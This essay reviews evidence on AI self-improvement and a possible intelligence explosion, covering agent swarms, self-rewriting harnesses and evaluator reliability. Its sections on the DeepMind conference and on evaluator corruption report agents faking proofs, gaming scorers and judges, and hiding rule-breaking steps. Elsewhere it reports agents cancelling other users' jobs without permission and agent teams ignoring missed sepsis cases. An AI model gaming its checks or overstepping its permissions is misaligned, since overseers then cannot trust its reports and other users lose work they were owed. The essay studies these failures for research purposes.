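In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) expects very fast AI progress but argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

His argument is strongest as a point about what it takes to keep progress at its current pace. AI companies have multiplied their staff, processors and budgets every year, and have made rapid but fairly steady progress. Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its current pace. Automating the researchers does not remove diminishing returns, so agents working on constant hardware would have to replace all the progress that used to come from growing budgets before they could speed anything up.

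*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) supports this with figures from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. On average, each doubling of tokens went with about 7% more experiments. A METR test found a similar pattern. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The progress curve for the agents comes from a single run.

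Naam uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures of 15% and 9% imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The size of the shortfall depends mostly on how much AI has actually helped. With r at 1, a shortfall of five to ten times corresponds to research becoming 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 index points, instead of four times. This smaller gain is plausible, since staff tend to overestimate their gains and labour is only one input to research. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of output, because agents may be choosing better experiments or a shortage of processors may be limiting how many are run.

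Recent gains can also differ from the average. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

Naam also sees no sign of acceleration. METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic, and *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training computing did not cause it. Smith also summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because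 r can exceed 1 even while ideas get harder to find.

The estimates therefore support Naam's view that the loop was too weak on average over the past two years, but not a figure as precise as five to ten. They also give little indication of how long the shortfall will last.

### Chips, electricity and training time

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that agents improving only software could progress especially rapidly because they don't have to wait for new factories. Their rate of progress would still depend on existing hardware.

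A company can reassign the chips it owns within months, as OpenAI did for its coding agents, but getting more chips depends on money and manufacturing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Together, these trends double the computing power purchased roughly every six months. If budgets stopped growing, doubling would take about 20 months.

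Budgets cannot grow at this rate for long, because another decade of it would multiply them almost 10,000-fold. Funding continues for now, and *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) forecasts that total AI investment will exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. The source, an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, also discusses how Anthropic and OpenAI could outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. If they did, scarce computing power would limit a network of agents with many owners more than it would limit either company's own agents.

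Electricity and data centres take longer to expand because they need sites, permits and grid connections. Local opposition can stop a project. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 data-centre projects cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled over three years. These losses are small compared with the expected investment, but a regional power shortage can still delay a particular company.

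Training time limits how fast the loop can run but does not stop it. If a training run takes three months, a company can produce at most four successive generations of models a year. If each generation doubled efficiency, the yearly gain would still be 16-fold, several times the usual estimates of today's pace. A company could also use better algorithms to finish a run sooner instead of training a larger model.

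Shortages of chips and electricity would mostly delay a speed-up, since companies can build more of both. The delay could still last years, and a loop that needed new hardware for every gain would improve only as fast as companies could build that hardware. If labour and experiments are complements, a fixed amount of hardware limits research effort, and the limit rises in proportion to the hardware. In the long run, research effort could then grow no faster than the supply of computing power. Harder ideas make each doubling take longer, but they set no such limit, even with r below 1.

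AI capability would be permanently capped only if computing power stopped growing and there were a limit on how much capability any algorithm could get from a given amount of it. Genewein and colleagues say it is unknown at what point such frictions would set in.

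## What do many agents gain over one, and what do they lose?

The returns to research depend partly on the parallel penalty, λ, and therefore on how well agents split the work. A company can speed up research by running many cheap copies of an agent if λ is close to 1, but the thousandth copy adds almost nothing if λ is close to 0.

### Splitting a task and putting it back together

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) assigned one agent as project manager and eight as programmers. The manager divided the task into eight pieces and gave one to each programmer. The agents could not see one another's reasoning and could share what they learned only through the manager's instructions or files in a shared folder.

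Other teams also let agents message each other, but this gets harder as the team grows. Nine agents form 36 pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million. A large group therefore needs a coordinator or a shared store of results, and each agent sees only a small part of what the others have done.

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a network of steps, in which a step is ready to start only after the steps it depends on have finished. A coordinator sends a new agent to a ready step whenever an existing agent runs out of ready steps. Extra agents help only if enough steps are ready at once. Suppose a project has 100 steps that take an hour each. If no step depends on another, 100 agents can finish in an hour. If 20 of the steps form a chain, the project takes at least 20 hours, so no number of agents can finish it more than five times as fast as one agent.

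Searches are best split among agents when they can try separate approaches and check any answer quickly. Only the best result counts, so 9,999 attempts can fail as long as one succeeds. Long chains of steps that depend on one another are hard to split. Kim and colleagues, cited in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), tested 260 configurations of agents and found that coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks.

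AI research contains both kinds of work. Agents can test many training methods side by side if they have enough processors, but each training run is a long chain of computations. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more processors allow more runs at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips make each run shorter.

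### Ten times the agents, three to five times the work

Letting a model write more tokens before it answers, which researchers call inference scaling, often improves its results. Ord treats a swarm, a large group of agents working in parallel, as another form of inference scaling. In the main results, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 475*, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent. Since the agents worked at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time.

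If four agents work twice as fast as one, then 4^λ = 2, so λ is 0.5. Ord's general estimate is that ten times as many agents do three to five times as much, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. The table uses that range to extrapolate to 10,000 agents. The last column gives how many tokens they would use per unit of work, compared with one agent.

| λ | Work of 4 agents | Work of 10 agents | Work of 10,000 agents | Tokens per unit of work, 10,000 agents |
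|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 3.2× | 100× | 100× |
| 0.6 | 2.3× | 4× | 250× | 40× |
| 0.7 | 2.6× | 5× | 630× | 16× |

A modest uncertainty about λ becomes a sixfold uncertainty about the output of 10,000 agents. There is also little reason to expect λ to stay constant over such a range. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that a constant λ is implausible because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, since they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In Trammell's model, useful research is limited by "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing, coordinating and combining work, whenever these are scarcer than researchers. Extra agents then add nothing until the tools improve.

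Copies of one model also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

However, Ord's data cover fairly short reasoning, and λ may be higher for longer reasoning. In an online comment, Ord notes that a single agent that keeps working will eventually exceed its context limit, about a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and must then continue from a summary of its own work. A swarm may become more competitive at that point, but Ord is unsure how much this helps, because the members of a swarm also have to rely on summaries of one another's work.

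Agents may also get better at working together, so a value of λ measured on this year's swarms may be wrong for next year's. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate prompts to organise them. The management researcher Mollick had expected people to spend years working out how to organise agents, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he writes that agents have learned to do it themselves.

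### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known success of a large swarm is in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

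According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Willison, the agents found the proof after about 88 hours. OpenAI then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. While working on the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 worked on it throughout, each sent an average of 270 messages and wrote about 13 million tokens, far more than in the short reasoning that Ord analysed.

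At Ord's values of λ, one agent would have needed between one and six years to do the same work. Willison calculates that the whole effort, which included other open problems and used about 300 billion tokens, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, whereas a single agent would have cost between $65,000 and about $410,000. By this reckoning, OpenAI spent most of the money on getting the answer in four days. The comparison is only illustrative, because a single agent might have got stuck and never found the proof.

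The Navier-Stokes problem suited a swarm of agents unusually well. According to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours*, the agents explored different approaches, exchanged intermediate findings and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to combine the promising ideas. They needed only one correct proof, and a computer could confirm it. Failed attempts wasted only computing power, and nobody had to wait for a laboratory experiment or a large training run. Most AI research lacks at least one of these advantages.

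It is also hard to know how much the number of agents contributed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a new internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and that it began work after its researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. There is a dispute over whether OpenAI benefited from another researcher's unpublished work. Even a hint about which method to use would have left the agents much less to search.

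Swarms have done less well on large software projects. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had a swarm build a web browser from scratch. Lin considers the browser a successful proof of concept but says in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that it "fell far short of polished software". The parts of a browser have to work together, so an excellent part cannot make up for bad ones.

### A false result that spread in 27 minutes

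Google DeepMind ran a simulated mathematics conference in which sharing results did harm as well as good. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes how 100 agents tried to prove 71 conjectures. They could post on a bulletin board, send direct messages and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof that passed the scoring program. Their instructions forbade cheating.

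In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems with valid proofs. Then one agent, stuck on a problem, found a way to get false proofs accepted. The accepted files went into the library, where other agents could copy the method, and 27 minutes later no problems were left. About 14% of the agents cheated. Roughly a quarter objected by auditing the work of others, boycotting the exercise or filing complaints, but only the scoring program could reject a proof.

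A swarm is good at finding flaws in an evaluator for the same reason it is good at finding proofs. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of noticing a flaw, 100 agents would have a 63% chance that at least one did. The shared library, which saves honest agents from repeating work, then makes the flaw available to every agent. In a self-improvement loop, later agents could build on the false gain before anyone discovered that it was false.

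The conference was a single case study with one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the 14% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in general.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Agents can also do worse in a group even when none of them cheats. People tend to leave a problem for someone else when others are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether AI agents do something similar.

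In the main experiment, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

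No program could do both, because catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to about $1,450 even if every treated patient has sepsis. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up. The researchers ran it about 30 times for each combination of model and team design, and compared the nine-agent team with a single agent running the same model.

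With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how a team did on another task.

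To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. Team members were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to somebody else. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task. They explained the gap less well on the news task, where the link held consistently only for Opus 4.7. The analysis relies on what agents happened to do in each run, so it cannot fully establish cause and effect.

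Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought the teams close to single-agent behaviour in nearly every case.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks with a deliberate conflict between safety and cost. The way the teams failed is still relevant to AI research, because a fault in how data, training code and tests fit together may not fall within any one agent's assignment. Adding agents divides the project into more assignments.

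### Agents with different owners

A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but this is harder when every agent works for a different person. Paliskara and colleagues studied that situation in 77 scenarios, each with a shared resource too scarce to satisfy everyone. They compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator that handled all the users' requests.

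In the scenario closest to AI research, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget. Each had jobs to run, some more important than others, and the budget could not cover them all. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
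| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Messages helped, but the teams still achieved less than half as much as the coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action dropped from 66% to 10%. Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a higher total for the group could still leave the users whose jobs were cut worse off.

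The teams also scored below the coordinator when they shared a queue for merging code, and mostly did when they booked urgent appointments at a full clinic. In a test with group orders and travel bookings, they honoured a particular user's request about half as often as the coordinator did. The message containing the request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but it entered that agent's context before the order went through in only 47% to 67% of runs.

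Each problem had a remedy, and with some remedies the teams outperformed the coordinator. Adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value put teams of four and eight ahead of the coordinator in the token-budget test. Three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams at the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. But the same lead agent hardly helped with group orders, where the best results came from blocking an agent from checking out until it had read its messages.

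These results suggest that poor organisation explains much of the loss, and that organisation can improve quickly once somebody diagnoses the problem. In a network with many owners, there may be nobody who can diagnose it. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may lack a team lead, and agents with no operator would have to solve the problem themselves.

### Does a swarm add intelligence, or only speed?

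Naam argues that swarms of agents are a poor route to superintelligence. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but in the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added, and may stop. He finds these gains far smaller than those assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion, both at 100 agents and when he extrapolates to a billion. Unless agents become much better at dividing problems, he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He says there is less experimental data than he would like.

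Ord draws nearly the opposite conclusion from measurements of swarms. Clark quotes him as having "hoped that the value of λ for AI agents would be lower", because this would make an intelligence explosion less likely. Instead, agents seem to lose about as much to duplication and coordination as teams of people do. In the earlier worked example, where β was 0.5, λ values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give an r of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, so none of them would stop the loop. A higher β would lower r and could stop it.

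Both can be right about the data, because they measure different things. Suppose that ten times as much thinking raises a model's score on a set of hard problems by 10 points. With λ at 0.5, a swarm of 10,000 agents does as much thinking as one agent given 100 times as long, so its score rises by 20 points. The swarm is 100 times as fast as one agent, but its gain in the problems it can solve is moderate, and each further tenfold increase in agents adds only 5 points.

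Research labour is an input to the growth equation, so Ord's measure is the right one to use there. It supports a feedback loop as long as research is mostly work that agents can already do and that many agents would simply finish sooner. Naam's objection is stronger if progress depends on ideas that no amount of work by current models would produce. The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence against a very low ceiling on what swarms can do, although the new model may have contributed more to it than the number of agents did.

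In Trammell's model, the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, which remains unresolved under either reading. If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual equation still holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion can still happen, though later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

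Trammell thinks replacing human researchers with AIs could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work at once, because AIs can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, expects better multi-agent methods to help models make use of more computing power than they ever had for a single task in training. Neither prediction includes a rate that could go into the equation.

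Trammell proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents start to repeat one another's work, then rerun the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes.

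## Have agents already improved their own designs?

Agents have rewritten their own harnesses, sped up training code and invented training methods for other models. Many of these gains lasted and carried over to new tasks. There is much less evidence that an improved agent is better at making the next improvement, which a feedback loop requires whether it involves one agent or many.

### Rewriting the harness

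The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can write such proofs for agents built on language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system is now outdated because it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but newer systems still build on its algorithm.

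A run begins with an archive containing one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. The program samples a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances and a large number of offspring lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
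4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents was useful. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their own parents, and a version of the system that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent did worse.

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. The model's parameters never changed, so the gain came from the harness. For example, the agents learned to replace a particular piece of text instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best one.

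The gain also carried over to other models and to Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages:

| Test | First agent | Best agent from the SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the run | 20% | 50% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini, an OpenAI model | 23% | 33% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |

A harness improvement can therefore outlast the model it was made for, unlike the context resets that Anthropic added for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

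To test whether self-improvement mattered, the researchers also ran a version in which the first agent made all the edits. It improved early on but soon levelled off. This suggests that the evolved agents were better editors, although the two versions were editing different agents by then. The design also assumes that an agent that is better at coding is better at improving itself. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, relies less on this assumption. Its search takes account of an agent's whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

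### Rewriting the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into an instruction for the next edit, and the agents could not change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can edit both the task agent and itself. While learning to review papers and design reward functions for robots, hyperagents gave themselves a tool for tracking performance and a memory of what had worked and why.

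The researchers then moved the evolved meta agents to a new task, grading answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each had 50 iterations to improve the same basic grader. The median gain in accuracy was 62 percentage points, compared with zero for the original meta agent. This gain somewhat overstates the improvement, since the basic grader scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

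The advantage from past self-improvement also shrank with time. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep editing themselves, the experienced hyperagents reached 64% accuracy and those starting afresh reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

The company Weco AI applied the idea to agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, AIDE², as two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed budget to improve code for tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness and keeps the new version if it earns a higher grade.

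In eight days the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. The best new agent kept several approaches open instead of always refining the leading solution. It also replaced its full history with short summaries, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for further attempts. It matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was not among the subjects of the tasks used to select it.

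However, Weco's production agent wrote all 99 rewrites, so the main run shows a fixed agent improving another agent. The successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they did not become more frequent.

Weco then ran what it calls an ignition test. It put an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent when improving the same starting agent. Over three runs each, final grades averaged 0.780 for the mid-run agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The mid-run agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent. Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to settle the question, but more would have cost too much.

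### Speeding up training code

Agents can also improve the code that trains models. An early example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025 that searches through populations of programs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites it as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure used to develop AI. Srikanth and colleagues point out that people still designed most of the search procedure in such systems.

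In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried a simpler method, called autoresearch, in which an agent edits a training program, runs it, and keeps the edit if the resulting model scores better. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, about 700 attempts produced 20 lasting changes. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, an average of about 0.6% per change. The changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers. They did not improve the agent making the edits, which ran on a different and far more capable model.

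A test that Anthropic repeats with each new model shows change over time more clearly. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read them as real training speed-ups. All the models start from the same code, so comparing them still shows that later models are much better at this kind of optimisation. The comparison does not show how much of that progress came from earlier models' work, because each attempt starts from the original code and people led the development of the models.

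### Training other models

The remaining experiments concern a model's parameters, or weights. In April 2026 Anthropic published Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. People would face the same difficulty in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

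The researchers scored each method by how much of a performance gap it recovered. A method recovers 0% if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100% if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 and training on correct answers would bring the strong model to 80, a score of 75 recovers three quarters of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% within another five days, using 800 agent-hours at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. A company could easily afford to repeat this. The comparison was uneven, though, because the agents could invent new methods and spent far more hours on the problem.

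The agents shared their findings and code, so each could build on the others' work. They progressed faster and further when people gave each a different starting direction. Without different starting directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, the duplication that the parallel penalty describes.

The agents' methods transferred unevenly. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers then used Anthropic's production training system to train Claude Sonnet 4 with a method that had previously recovered 78% of the gap. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method poorly, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data on which they were found.

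Results transferred better in a later Anthropic project. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Five agents worked on each fault, and each method took about 30 minutes to train on one processor. The leading methods reduced every fault on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

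For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers also submitted ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison.

One part of the project came close to a model building its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 devised training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and with only about 2,400 training examples, that early version approached the released model's scores on the ten faults. But the project measured those faults, not research ability, and a more honest model is not necessarily better at training the next one.

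### How a bad evaluator corrupts the loop

All these systems keep changes that get good scores from an evaluator. Every score reflects both real quality and error, so keeping the highest-scoring changes selects for overestimated quality as well as real quality.

Random error can look like progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that if a loop tests 99 changes, none of which helps, and the errors are independent, it will still accept about four on average, and its score will appear to rise by 2.5 times the typical error. AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and two further runs accepted two and four, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement. AIDE²'s results on outside benchmarks are much stronger evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine also gained less outside its selection tasks. In a separate run on Polyglot, its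 score rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks used for selection, but by only 16.5 on the full benchmark.

A flaw that agents can exploit does more damage, because repeating the test gives the same wrong result. Suppose one change makes an agent 1 point better, while another exploits a scoring bug worth 20 points. The loop keeps the exploit and rejects the real improvement, which scores 19 points lower, and later generations inherit the exploit. In a group, other agents can also copy the exploit within minutes, as they did at Google DeepMind's simulated conference.

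Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe two loops that went wrong in this way. In one, a model learned from its own judge. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, so adding a second judge may not help. In the other loop, a robotics agent had to reach a target zone and learned to stop exactly on its boundary. Its changes kept passing their tests, but it never completed the task in 123 rounds.

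Anthropic's agents looked for shortcuts too. In the weak-to-strong project, they noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem is often correct, which let them score well without solving the research problem. In the later project, monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others hid steps that broke the rules.

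Good experimental design can limit how much agents game their benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept the test examples hidden and had another model check the agents' code. They also combined several benchmarks so that a method scored zero unless it improved on all of them. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. Self-improvement also doesn't have to make agents more prone to cheating. AIDE² graded its agents on data they could not see, and the share of cases in which they gamed a separate set of programming tasks fell from 55% to 32% during the run, although nobody had selected for this.

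These safeguards work best when a computer can check the result. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is strongest where the evaluator is most reliable. Formal proof checkers ranked as the most reliable and a model's opinion of its own work as the least. A good deal of the work in AI research, such as judging whether a surprising result matters, has to rely on the weaker kinds of evaluation.

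### Does each gain make the next one easier?

Rising scores within a run don't show whether the improver has become better at improving agents, because the agent it works on changes too. Gains may shrink because the easy changes have run out, even if the improver has become better. They may also grow because the agent has become easier to improve. A fair test would be to give an earlier and a later improver copies of the same agent and the same budget, then compare the results.

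Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies, up to mid-October 2026, that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, only four compared it with the original on matched budgets. In one of them, MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9. In another, an older program called STOP, the updated improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models. Only 22% of the 90 studies checked the results of two or more complete runs, so luck may explain some of the other studies' results.

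These comparisons make it plausible that agents can sometimes become better improvers, but they do not show that the advantage keeps growing. Gains shrank in some longer runs. In ECG-RSI, a system that revises its own training data, three successive rounds brought gains of 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points on outside benchmarks. Gains often shrink as scores approach a ceiling, so the method may still have been getting better, but these results provide no evidence of acceleration.

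Public studies may also lag behind companies' internal work, since outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. A September 2026 survey, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It finds that existing studies have not yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

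## How long a task can agents finish on their own?

Most of the experiments described so far gave agents short tasks that could be scored quickly. Developing a new model takes many months, so a self-improvement loop that runs without people needs agents that can finish much longer tasks. The best-known measure of their progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people.

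### The measurement, step by step

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task might be to write a particular function or to train a program that classifies data. Each task comes with full instructions and a scoring program.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

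Next, an agent attempts each task six times within a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program and correct those scores.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's success to the logarithm of human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time skilled people take. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are 1 at a 50% chance and 4 at an 80% chance. The number α reflects how capable the agent is, and β is how fast its odds fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

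The last step is to find where the curve crosses 50%. At that point the odds are 1, so the left side of the equation is 0 and log₂(t) equals α/β. The table shows a curve for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6.

| Time a skilled person takes | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of success | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 8% |

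The same curve crosses 80% at about 48 minutes, so this agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, from just over three quarters on one-hour tasks to nearly a quarter on 16-hour tasks.

### What the number means

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a four-hour horizon may need less than an hour for a task that takes a person four. An agent can also run for days on many small jobs without having a horizon of days.

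When METR measures the length of a task, it counts only work that can't easily be split up, so solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A METR note from January 2026 describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace half the time. Running more agents therefore doesn't by itself lengthen the horizon, although a group of agents may finish a long project if somebody can divide it into shorter pieces.

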